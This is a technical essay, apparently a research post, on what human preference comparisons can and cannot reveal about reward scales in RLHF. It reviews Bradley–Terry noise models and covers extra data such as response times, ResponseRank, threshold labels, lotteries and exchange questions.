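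According to the paper, noisy comparisons are enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment, but in some environments perfect comparisons of parts of trajectories are not enough. Neither kind of comparison guarantees that the learned reward will work in a new environment, which might allow steps that were impossible in the original one. The data would contain no information about the rewards for those steps.

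### Is Boltzmann noise special?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* attributes the extra information to Boltzmann noise and warns that this "will not hold for many other kinds of decision noise". To test this, the table gives the probability that a rater chooses the middle trajectory over the lowest under four kinds of noise.

| Noise | Returns 0, 1, 2 | Returns 0, 1.8, 2 |
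|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A mistake one time in ten, whatever the gap | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic (Boltzmann) | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise difference | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The warning holds for the second row, where mistakes are unrelated to the gap, and for noise that varies freely from pair to pair. But the gaps can be recovered under normal noise just as they can under logistic noise. The paper's results for noisy comparisons would hold for any known, continuous, strictly increasing link, because an analyst can invert it. If the link is unknown but shared by all pairs, sufficiently varied data still determine everything except the unit and the constant.

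### Two impossibility results

A developer who knows only the ordering may be unable to choose between a safe option and a gamble. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example. A perfect rater always prefers the best of three outcomes to the middle one, and the middle one to the worst. An agent can either take the middle outcome or accept an even chance of the best and the worst. The rater's choices fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1, but they also fit rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The gamble averages −0.25 under the first set, which makes the middle outcome better, and 0.25 under the second, which makes the gamble better.

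The paper's lemma states this result for any link whose slope has no positive lower bound, which is too broad. A strictly increasing link can have zero slope at a single point, and exact probabilities would still reveal every gap. The lower bound matters because it limits how many comparisons an algorithm needs. In the paper's main theorem, this limit grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope over the possible range of gaps. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Allowing gaps of up to 5 therefore makes the limit about 1,400 times larger than if all gaps were close to zero.

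Another lemma in the paper covers the case where the link is unknown. For example, the best outcome beats the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle beats the worst 80 per cent, and the best beats the worst 90.3 per cent. A logistic link fits these probabilities with a reward gap of 0.847 between best and middle and 1.386 between middle and worst, while a piecewise-linear link fits them with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3.

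The agent again chooses between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two. The gamble is better if its chance of the best outcome is above 62.1 per cent under the logistic link, or above 60 per cent under the straight-line link. The lemma is true, but the paper's printed example gives the best outcome a 39 per cent chance, so the middle outcome is better under both links and the example fails to show that the choice depends on the link. Swapping the two probabilities fixes this, because with a 61 per cent chance of the best outcome, the middle outcome is better under the logistic link and the gamble is better under the straight-line link. The formula for the straight-line link also needs a correction for negative gaps.

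In the repaired example, the wrong decision loses only about 1 per cent of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The loss can be much larger if any common link is possible. From the three probabilities, we can then infer only that the lower gap is larger than the upper one, so the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent. Comparisons with more outcomes would narrow this range, and outcomes whose rewards fill an interval would determine the threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore show only that an unknown link can prevent an agent from finding the best policy.

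### A reward or its exponential

Every claim so far about average rewards assumes that the number to average is the one whose differences enter the link function, but the choices don't establish this. An analyst can write the Bradley–Terry model with rewards or with their exponentials, called worths. Sun and colleagues write it both ways, calling the worth the utility and the reward its logarithm.

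Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.8.

| Scale | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Exponential of the reward | 1 | 2.72 | 6.05 | 3.52 |

B is better than an even chance of A or C on the reward scale but worse on the exponential scale. Both scales predict the same choices between any two responses, so more comparisons can't show which scale ranks B correctly against the gamble. Knowing the link doesn't help either, because it only relates differences on the reward scale to choice probabilities, and ratios on the exponential scale give the same probabilities.

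Random utility models have the same ambiguity. A rater who adds noise to the reward and picks the larger total makes the same choices as one who multiplies the exponential of the reward by the exponential of that noise and picks the larger product. The choices therefore don't show whether the noise is added or multiplied.

The developer's choice of scale has a large effect on training. If the original model writes the three responses equally often and β is 1, training on the rewards gives A, B and C probabilities of 10, 28 and 62 per cent. Training on the exponentials of the rewards gives 1, 3 and 96 per cent.

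A mathematical reason to prefer the reward scale is that it gives the trained model a simple interpretation. With β equal to 1, training multiplies the original model's odds of writing C instead of B by the odds that a rater chooses C over B. But this isn't evidence that anyone would prefer B to an even chance of A or C.

Choices between lotteries do provide such evidence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between lotteries meet certain conditions, the person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Baccelli and Mongin point out that even this uniqueness depends on the form of the representation, because the exponential of the average ranks the lotteries the same way. This does not matter to a developer who has already decided to rank lotteries by an average, because only one scale,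 apart from its zero and unit, then gives the right ranking.

### Does a larger gap mean a stronger preference?

Lotteries reveal a person's attitude to risk, which may differ from the strength of their preferences. Someone might choose B over an even chance of A or C because they dislike uncertainty, even if moving from B to C would please them more than moving from A to B. In the 1950s, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued that utility differences derived from lotteries therefore shouldn't be read as differences in strength of preference. Strength of preference matters when a developer must decide whether a large improvement for one prompt, or one person, outweighs several small ones elsewhere.

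Baccelli and Mongin extend this argument to choice frequencies. They also rely on Savage's example of a boy who wavers between a pony and either of two bicycles but doesn't hesitate between the bicycles. If frequencies measured strength of preference, two very small differences would have to add up to a large one. Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes discussed the example in a 1965 review and, on Baccelli and Mongin's reading, admitted that they couldn't fully answer it.

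Another objection, from Baccelli and Mongin, is that theories of random choice were developed for people who have no stable preference ordering, or who have one but make mistakes when acting on it. They find it strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences as well. I don't find this convincing for people who make mistakes. A person can have stable preferences of different strengths and make more mistakes when the preference is weak, which is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

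Luce and Suppes came from a tradition that treats utility as a quantity to be measured, and Suppes drew no sharp line between measuring physical and psychological properties. On this approach, choice frequencies rank the gaps between options, as in Davidson and Marschak's definition, and experiments test whether any numbers fit that ranking. Economists objected that choices provide no evidence about differences in preference, but Luce and Suppes saw choice frequencies as one way to measure them. Baccelli and Mongin say it is unclear whether Suppes took differences measured this way to be differences in strength of preference, although he often used the two ideas interchangeably.

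The measurement approach works best when options differ in only one respect. In Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, people accepted a gamble more often as its prize rose, and a larger prize clearly made the gamble more attractive. The approach works badly when some differences are easier to see than others, as with the two bicycles or the spelling error. A developer might reasonably treat Bradley–Terry gaps among similar drafts of one answer as a rough guide to strength of preference. Across prompts as different as proofreading and medical advice, the gaps partly measure how easily raters notice an improvement, so averaging them can favor an obvious correction over an important one.

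## Further data that fix the scale

Besides asking raters to choose between two answers, a developer can time their choices, ask whether a single answer is good enough, or ask which of two improvements they would rather have. These data can determine the size of reward gaps even when noise differs from pair to pair, but each method needs a new assumption about how people respond. Rankings and repeated judgments mainly give information about the noise.

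### Why fast choices suggest large gaps

Psychologists have found that people decide faster when a choice is easy, both when they judge which of two numbers is larger and when they pick the color they like better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern to recover preferences without knowing how the noise is distributed. In their model, the difference a rater perceives between the options on a given occasion determines both the choice and the time it takes. That time can be any decreasing function of the size of the difference, whichever option it favors.

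Choices alone can mislead an analyst about which option a person values more. Suppose a person can take a sure payment of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and the sure payment looks better 60 per cent of the time. But the gamble sometimes looks much better, so its average value to the person is slightly higher. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly rank the sure payment above the gamble.

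The analyst would see the problem in the response times. The sure payment is never preferred by more than 0.83 units, while the gamble can be preferred by as much as 2.31, so the fastest fifth of choices are all for the gamble.

To state the theorem, let p be the probability that a rater chooses A over B. Let T_A(t) be the share of A's wins that take no longer than t, and T_B(t) the same share for B's wins. If

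p·T_A(t) ≥ (1 − p)·T_B(t) for every t,

then A's reward is at least as high as B's. In other words, whatever the time limit, A must win at least half of the choices that raters make within it.

The proof works because the choices made within a time limit are those with a perceived difference above some size v. The condition therefore means that A leads by more than v at least as often as B does, for every v. Adding up these frequencies over all v shows that A's average lead is not negative. The proof assumes only that the noise averages zero, an assumption that was not enough when the analyst had only choices. In the gamble example, neither option passes the test, so the analyst draws no conclusion.

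If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank the gaps between rewards. Suppose A's reward is g above B's, and A wins with probability p. A's perceived lead is then as likely to exceed 2g as to fall below zero, and each has probability 1 − p. The leads above 2g produce A's fastest wins, which make up a share (1 − p)/p of all its wins. If A wins 73.1 per cent of the time, this share is 36.8 per cent. The slowest of these wins therefore takes as long as a choice with a perceived lead of 2g.

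A shorter time at this percentile means a larger gap, even if the spread of the noise differs between pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that average or median times would not work. If the rewards fill an interval, ranking the gaps determines the reward up to a positive affine transformation, by the earlier argument from Cauchy's equation.

If all pairs share the same link, response times can predict the choice probability for a pair that nobody has compared. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and a logistic link, which the analyst does not know. C beats B 88.1 per cent of the time, and its perceived lead exceeds the true gap of 2 in half of all comparisons. The fastest 56.8 per cent (0.5/0.881) of C's wins over B therefore have leads above 2, and the slowest of these gives the response time for a lead of 2. C beats A within that time in 73.1 per cent of comparisons, which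 is also the probability that B beats A.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their first test recovers the right order whenever the data come from a probit or logit model with such response times. The same holds for drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), adds an application to data and reports highly accurate predictions.

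Using choice times to rank gaps across pairs requires the same function from gap to time for every pair. This assumption may fail for the same reason as the assumption of a common link. In the numerical version of Savage's example, the perceived values of the two bicycles usually differ by about 0.3, and those of the pony and a bicycle by about 1. The model therefore predicts that the boy takes longer to choose between the bicycles. If he chooses quickly because the bicycles are easy to compare, the analyst will overestimate the gap between them.

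### ResponseRank

These theorems require the whole distribution of response times for a pair, but most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair. ResponseRank, a training method that Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, instead combines data from different pairs. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as those by one rater, and ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. This avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. The method assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to mean stronger preferences.

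The reward model is trained to reproduce each ranking of comparisons. A comparison's score is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Each ranking also includes an extra item that has a score of zero and always comes last. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, gives the ranking's probability. Starting from the top, each item is drawn from those left with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

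Suppose a rater made one choice quickly and another slowly. If the reward model gives them reward differences of 2 and 1, the observed ranking has probability 0.49 under ResponseRank. If it gives them differences of 1 and 2, the probability is 0.22. Under ordinary Bradley–Terry training, both pairs of differences would fit the choices equally well. With only one comparison in a group, ResponseRank is identical to Bradley–Terry.

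Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters who worked at different speeds and made errors about 8 per cent of the time. Each of the 100 runs used 50 training comparisons. The table gives the correlation between the true and learned sizes of reward gaps, followed by accuracy on new choices.

| Method | Logistic choices, separate noise in times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|
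| Bradley–Terry | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, grouped by rater | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, one group for everyone | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |

Without grouping, the method did worse than ignoring response times, although the paper's text describes the ungrouped version as slightly better than Bradley–Terry.

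Real response times did not help. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, and tested them on RewardBench 2. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6 per cent, while ResponseRank scored 47.2 with response times and 47.7 with random rankings. MultiPref's raters also had to grade several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. A dataset that timed only the choice would allow a fairer test.

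Ranking by whether raters called their preference "clear" or "slight" gave 53.2 per cent, which was not a statistically significant gain. Ranking by agreement among the four raters gave 55.6 per cent and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But it needed four judgments per pair, so it used nearly three times as many judgments in total. Agreement is also largely an estimate of the choice probability, so using it to rank gaps again requires something close to a common link.

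### Two thresholds for each response

Pairwise choices alone cannot identify both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels per response, which show whether its perceived value reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. A rater could supply both labels by calling the response bad, normal or good.

Suppose a response's perceived value is normal, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that it reaches threshold k is

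q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s).

Write z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), the normal score of this probability. Then

r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, which gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84.1 per cent of judgments put a response above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, the normal scores are 1 and 0, so its mean r and standard deviation s are both 1. If another response gets 69.1 and 50 per cent, its scores are 0.5 and 0, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Comparisons between the two would split evenly and would not show which was noisier.

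The thresholds supply the zero and the unit of the scale. The labels also remove the separate unknown constant and unit for each prompt, unless raters apply different thresholds to different prompts, such as expecting more from a tax answer than from a poem. The formula also assumes normal noise. This assumption cannot be tested with two labels, because some r and s fit any two probabilities with q₁ > q₂, but it could be checked with a third threshold.

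Labels on single responses also include noise that cancels in comparisons, such as the effect of a rater's generous mood. This helps estimate a response's full variance, but it conflicts with the paper's joint model, which assumes independent noise and uses the same variance for labels and comparisons.

The labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model's scores or from language models acting as judges. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

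| Method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Two thresholds, labels from a reward model | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Two thresholds, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

The gains on a second benchmark, PPE-P, were smaller or absent. After training on MultiPref, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels scored 58.2 per cent and Bradley–Terry scored 59.3. After training on HelpSteer3, the scores were 61.4 and 60.9 respectively. When the reward models picked the best of several responses, the two-threshold versions made better choices than the alternatives, according to a separate reward model. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean improved the choices further.

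It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from identification. The labels contained knowledge from other models, which could also have improved a Bradley–Terry model. Each response also got one fixed score, so the labels contained no direct information about how much human judgments of that response vary.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also adds labels of good, normal and bad, to a model that predicts a probability for each possible rating. Across four model sizes, adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Benchmarks that ask which of two responses is better are a poor test of such labels, because correcting the zero of the scale shifts both responses' scores equally and doesn't change which is higher.

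### Choices between lotteries

A developer could offer raters a choice between response B and a lottery that gives C with probability q and A otherwise. If raters maximize expected reward, they are indifferent when B's reward equals the lottery's expected reward. With A's reward set to 0 and C's to 1, B's reward is the value of q at which choices split evenly. If A, B and C originally have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, choices split evenly at q = 1/3.

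This method determines the reward up to a positive affine transformation without requiring a common link. It needs only noise with a median of zero, because the developer looks for an even split and ignores the size of any majority. It can also show whether to average rewards or their exponentials. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.8, choices would split evenly at q = 0.56 if raters average the rewards, and at q = 0.34 if they average the exponentials.

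Finding the q at which raters split evenly takes many judgments. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and logistic noise, raters would choose a lottery with q = 0.43 over B only 57 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that majority from an even split takes about 350 judgments by the standard used for earlier tests.

The assumption about expected reward is also open to doubt. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, warn that utility and subjective probability are hard to separate. Mosteller and Nogee's gambling experiment, for instance, measures utility if people accept the stated probabilities, but the same experiment measures how people perceive probabilities if utility is proportional to money.

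One remedy is to use a single chance event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose gamble 1 gives X if the event happens and W if it doesn't, while gamble 2 gives Z if it happens and Y if it doesn't. Someone who prefers gamble 2 must value Z and Y together more than X and W together. Rearranging gives

r(Z) − r(W) > r(X) − r(Y),

so the choice ranks two reward gaps.

### Asking which exchange is better

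Suppes and Winet also propose asking about gaps without gambling. In their example, an experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then lets her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She should trade the toaster if the waffle iron is a bigger improvement on it than the blender is on the waxer.

They prove that if such choices satisfy eleven axioms, differences in some utility function represent them, and this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. One axiom requires a midpoint between any two options, and another requires adjacent gaps to add up consistently. In the proof, they measure a gap by repeatedly halving it. Six appliances are too few to satisfy the axioms, but more items give a better approximation. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why ranking comparisons by strength can identify a reward.

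Under a common link, an analyst infers the ranking of gaps from choice probabilities. With exchange questions, raters give this ranking directly, so the analyst only needs to assume that the noise has median zero. Exchange questions also work across prompts. For example, a developer could ask whether a rater would rather correct a spelling mistake in one answer or dangerous medical advice in another. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the spelling correction the larger gap if raters notice it more reliably. In an exchange question, the developer can point out both errors and ask which correction matters more. The answers still leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, because every constant cancels within a gap.

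The new assumption is that the value of one improvement does not depend on the other. This fails if two answers in the same conversation contain the same error, since fixing one makes fixing the other less urgent. Developers can avoid some of these cases by using unrelated prompts.

Suppes and Winet also suggest asking how much a person would pay for each exchange. The payments need not be proportional to utility, as long as the person would pay more for larger improvements. Payments from different people would still not measure utility in a common unit, because a given sum matters more to a poor rater than to a rich one.

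### Rankings of three or more responses

Choices from three options can distinguish some noise distributions that give identical choice probabilities for pairs. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the noise is Gumbel, a rater picks A from the three 66.5 per cent of the time. Reversing the sign of the noise leaves every pairwise probability unchanged, but the rater now picks A from the three 70.2 per cent of the time. Telling the two noise distributions apart takes about 1,300 choices.

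Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, only Gumbel noise matches the Bradley–Terry formula's extension to sets of three. The match must hold for all possible rewards, so testing it requires many different triples. *On a Functional Equation Related to Thurstone Models* (Yellott, 1978) shows that this uniqueness doesn't extend to every noise distribution, by constructing different ones that no experiment with three options can tell apart. If the noise can be correlated, even larger sets can't identify its distribution, because a disturbance shared by all the responses never affects which one wins.

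Yellott (1980) proved in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* that ranking n responses distinguishes these noise distributions only as well as choosing the best from every set of up to n, even though a full ranking has more possible results than a single choice. The instructions can also affect the rankings. Raters who apply the Bradley–Terry rule repeatedly to find the best response, then the next best, produce slightly different rankings from raters who start with the worst. For three responses, the probability of any given ranking differs by at most 0.05 between the two procedures.

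A pairwise reward model doesn't require the noise on single responses, so rankings are useful in practice mainly because they supply closed triangles of comparisons. But a single ranking can't contain a cycle, so testing for cycles requires separate comparisons.

### Asking the same rater twice

As shown earlier, asking the same rater about a pair twice helps separate that rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters. A method that ranks pairs by agreement can't separate the two. If 60 per cent of raters consistently prefer B and the rest consistently prefer A, the method would treat the preference as weak, although every rater has a clear one.

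Two judgments per rater reveal the average choice probability and its variance across raters, but not the full distribution. More repetitions give more detail. With enough repetitions of enough pairs, a developer can also estimate a separate reward for each rater, still in units of that rater's own noise, and check whether the rater's choices fit a common link.

The design assumes that raters make a fresh judgment each time. Suppose every rater chooses A 73.1 per cent of the time, so the true logistic gap is 1, but 30 per cent of raters remember their first answer and repeat it. Disagreement between the two judgments falls from 39 to 28 per cent, and an analyst who treats the two judgments as independent estimates a gap of 1.6. Spacing out the repetitions, as Tversky did, reduces this problem.

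### Costs and assumptions

| Data | Main addition | New assumption | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Order of rewards under asymmetric noise, or size order of gaps under symmetric noise | Larger perceived differences give faster choices | Almost none to record, but the theorems need many judgments per pair |
| Two thresholds | Mean and spread of each response, on one scale for all prompts | Normal noise and fixed thresholds | Many short judgments of each response |
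| Lotteries | Ratios between gaps | Raters maximize expected reward | Three responses per question, with several values of q |
| Exchanges | Size order of gaps, including across prompts | Improvements have independent values | Up to four responses per question |
| Rankings of three or more | Information about noise on single responses | Independent noise with one distribution | More responses to read at once |
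| Repeated judgments | Inconsistency separated from disagreement | Raters do not remember their answers | At least twice as many judgments |

Response times are the cheapest data to collect, but developers have little reason to rely on them yet, given the MultiPref result. The threshold method is the only one in the table that compares the overall quality of answers to different prompts, but it is expensive if the labels come from people. In the worked example, 100 judgments of the first response would give a standard error of about 0.15 for its standard deviation.

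For training under a shared divergence budget, exchange questions are the most direct way to learn which improvements matter more. A developer could first use them to rank 15 reference improvements by size. If raters were perfectly consistent, four more questions would place any new improvement between two neighbors on that list, so placing one improvement for each of 10,000 prompts would take 40,000 questions. With noisy raters, each question would need several judgments, especially when two improvements were nearly equal.
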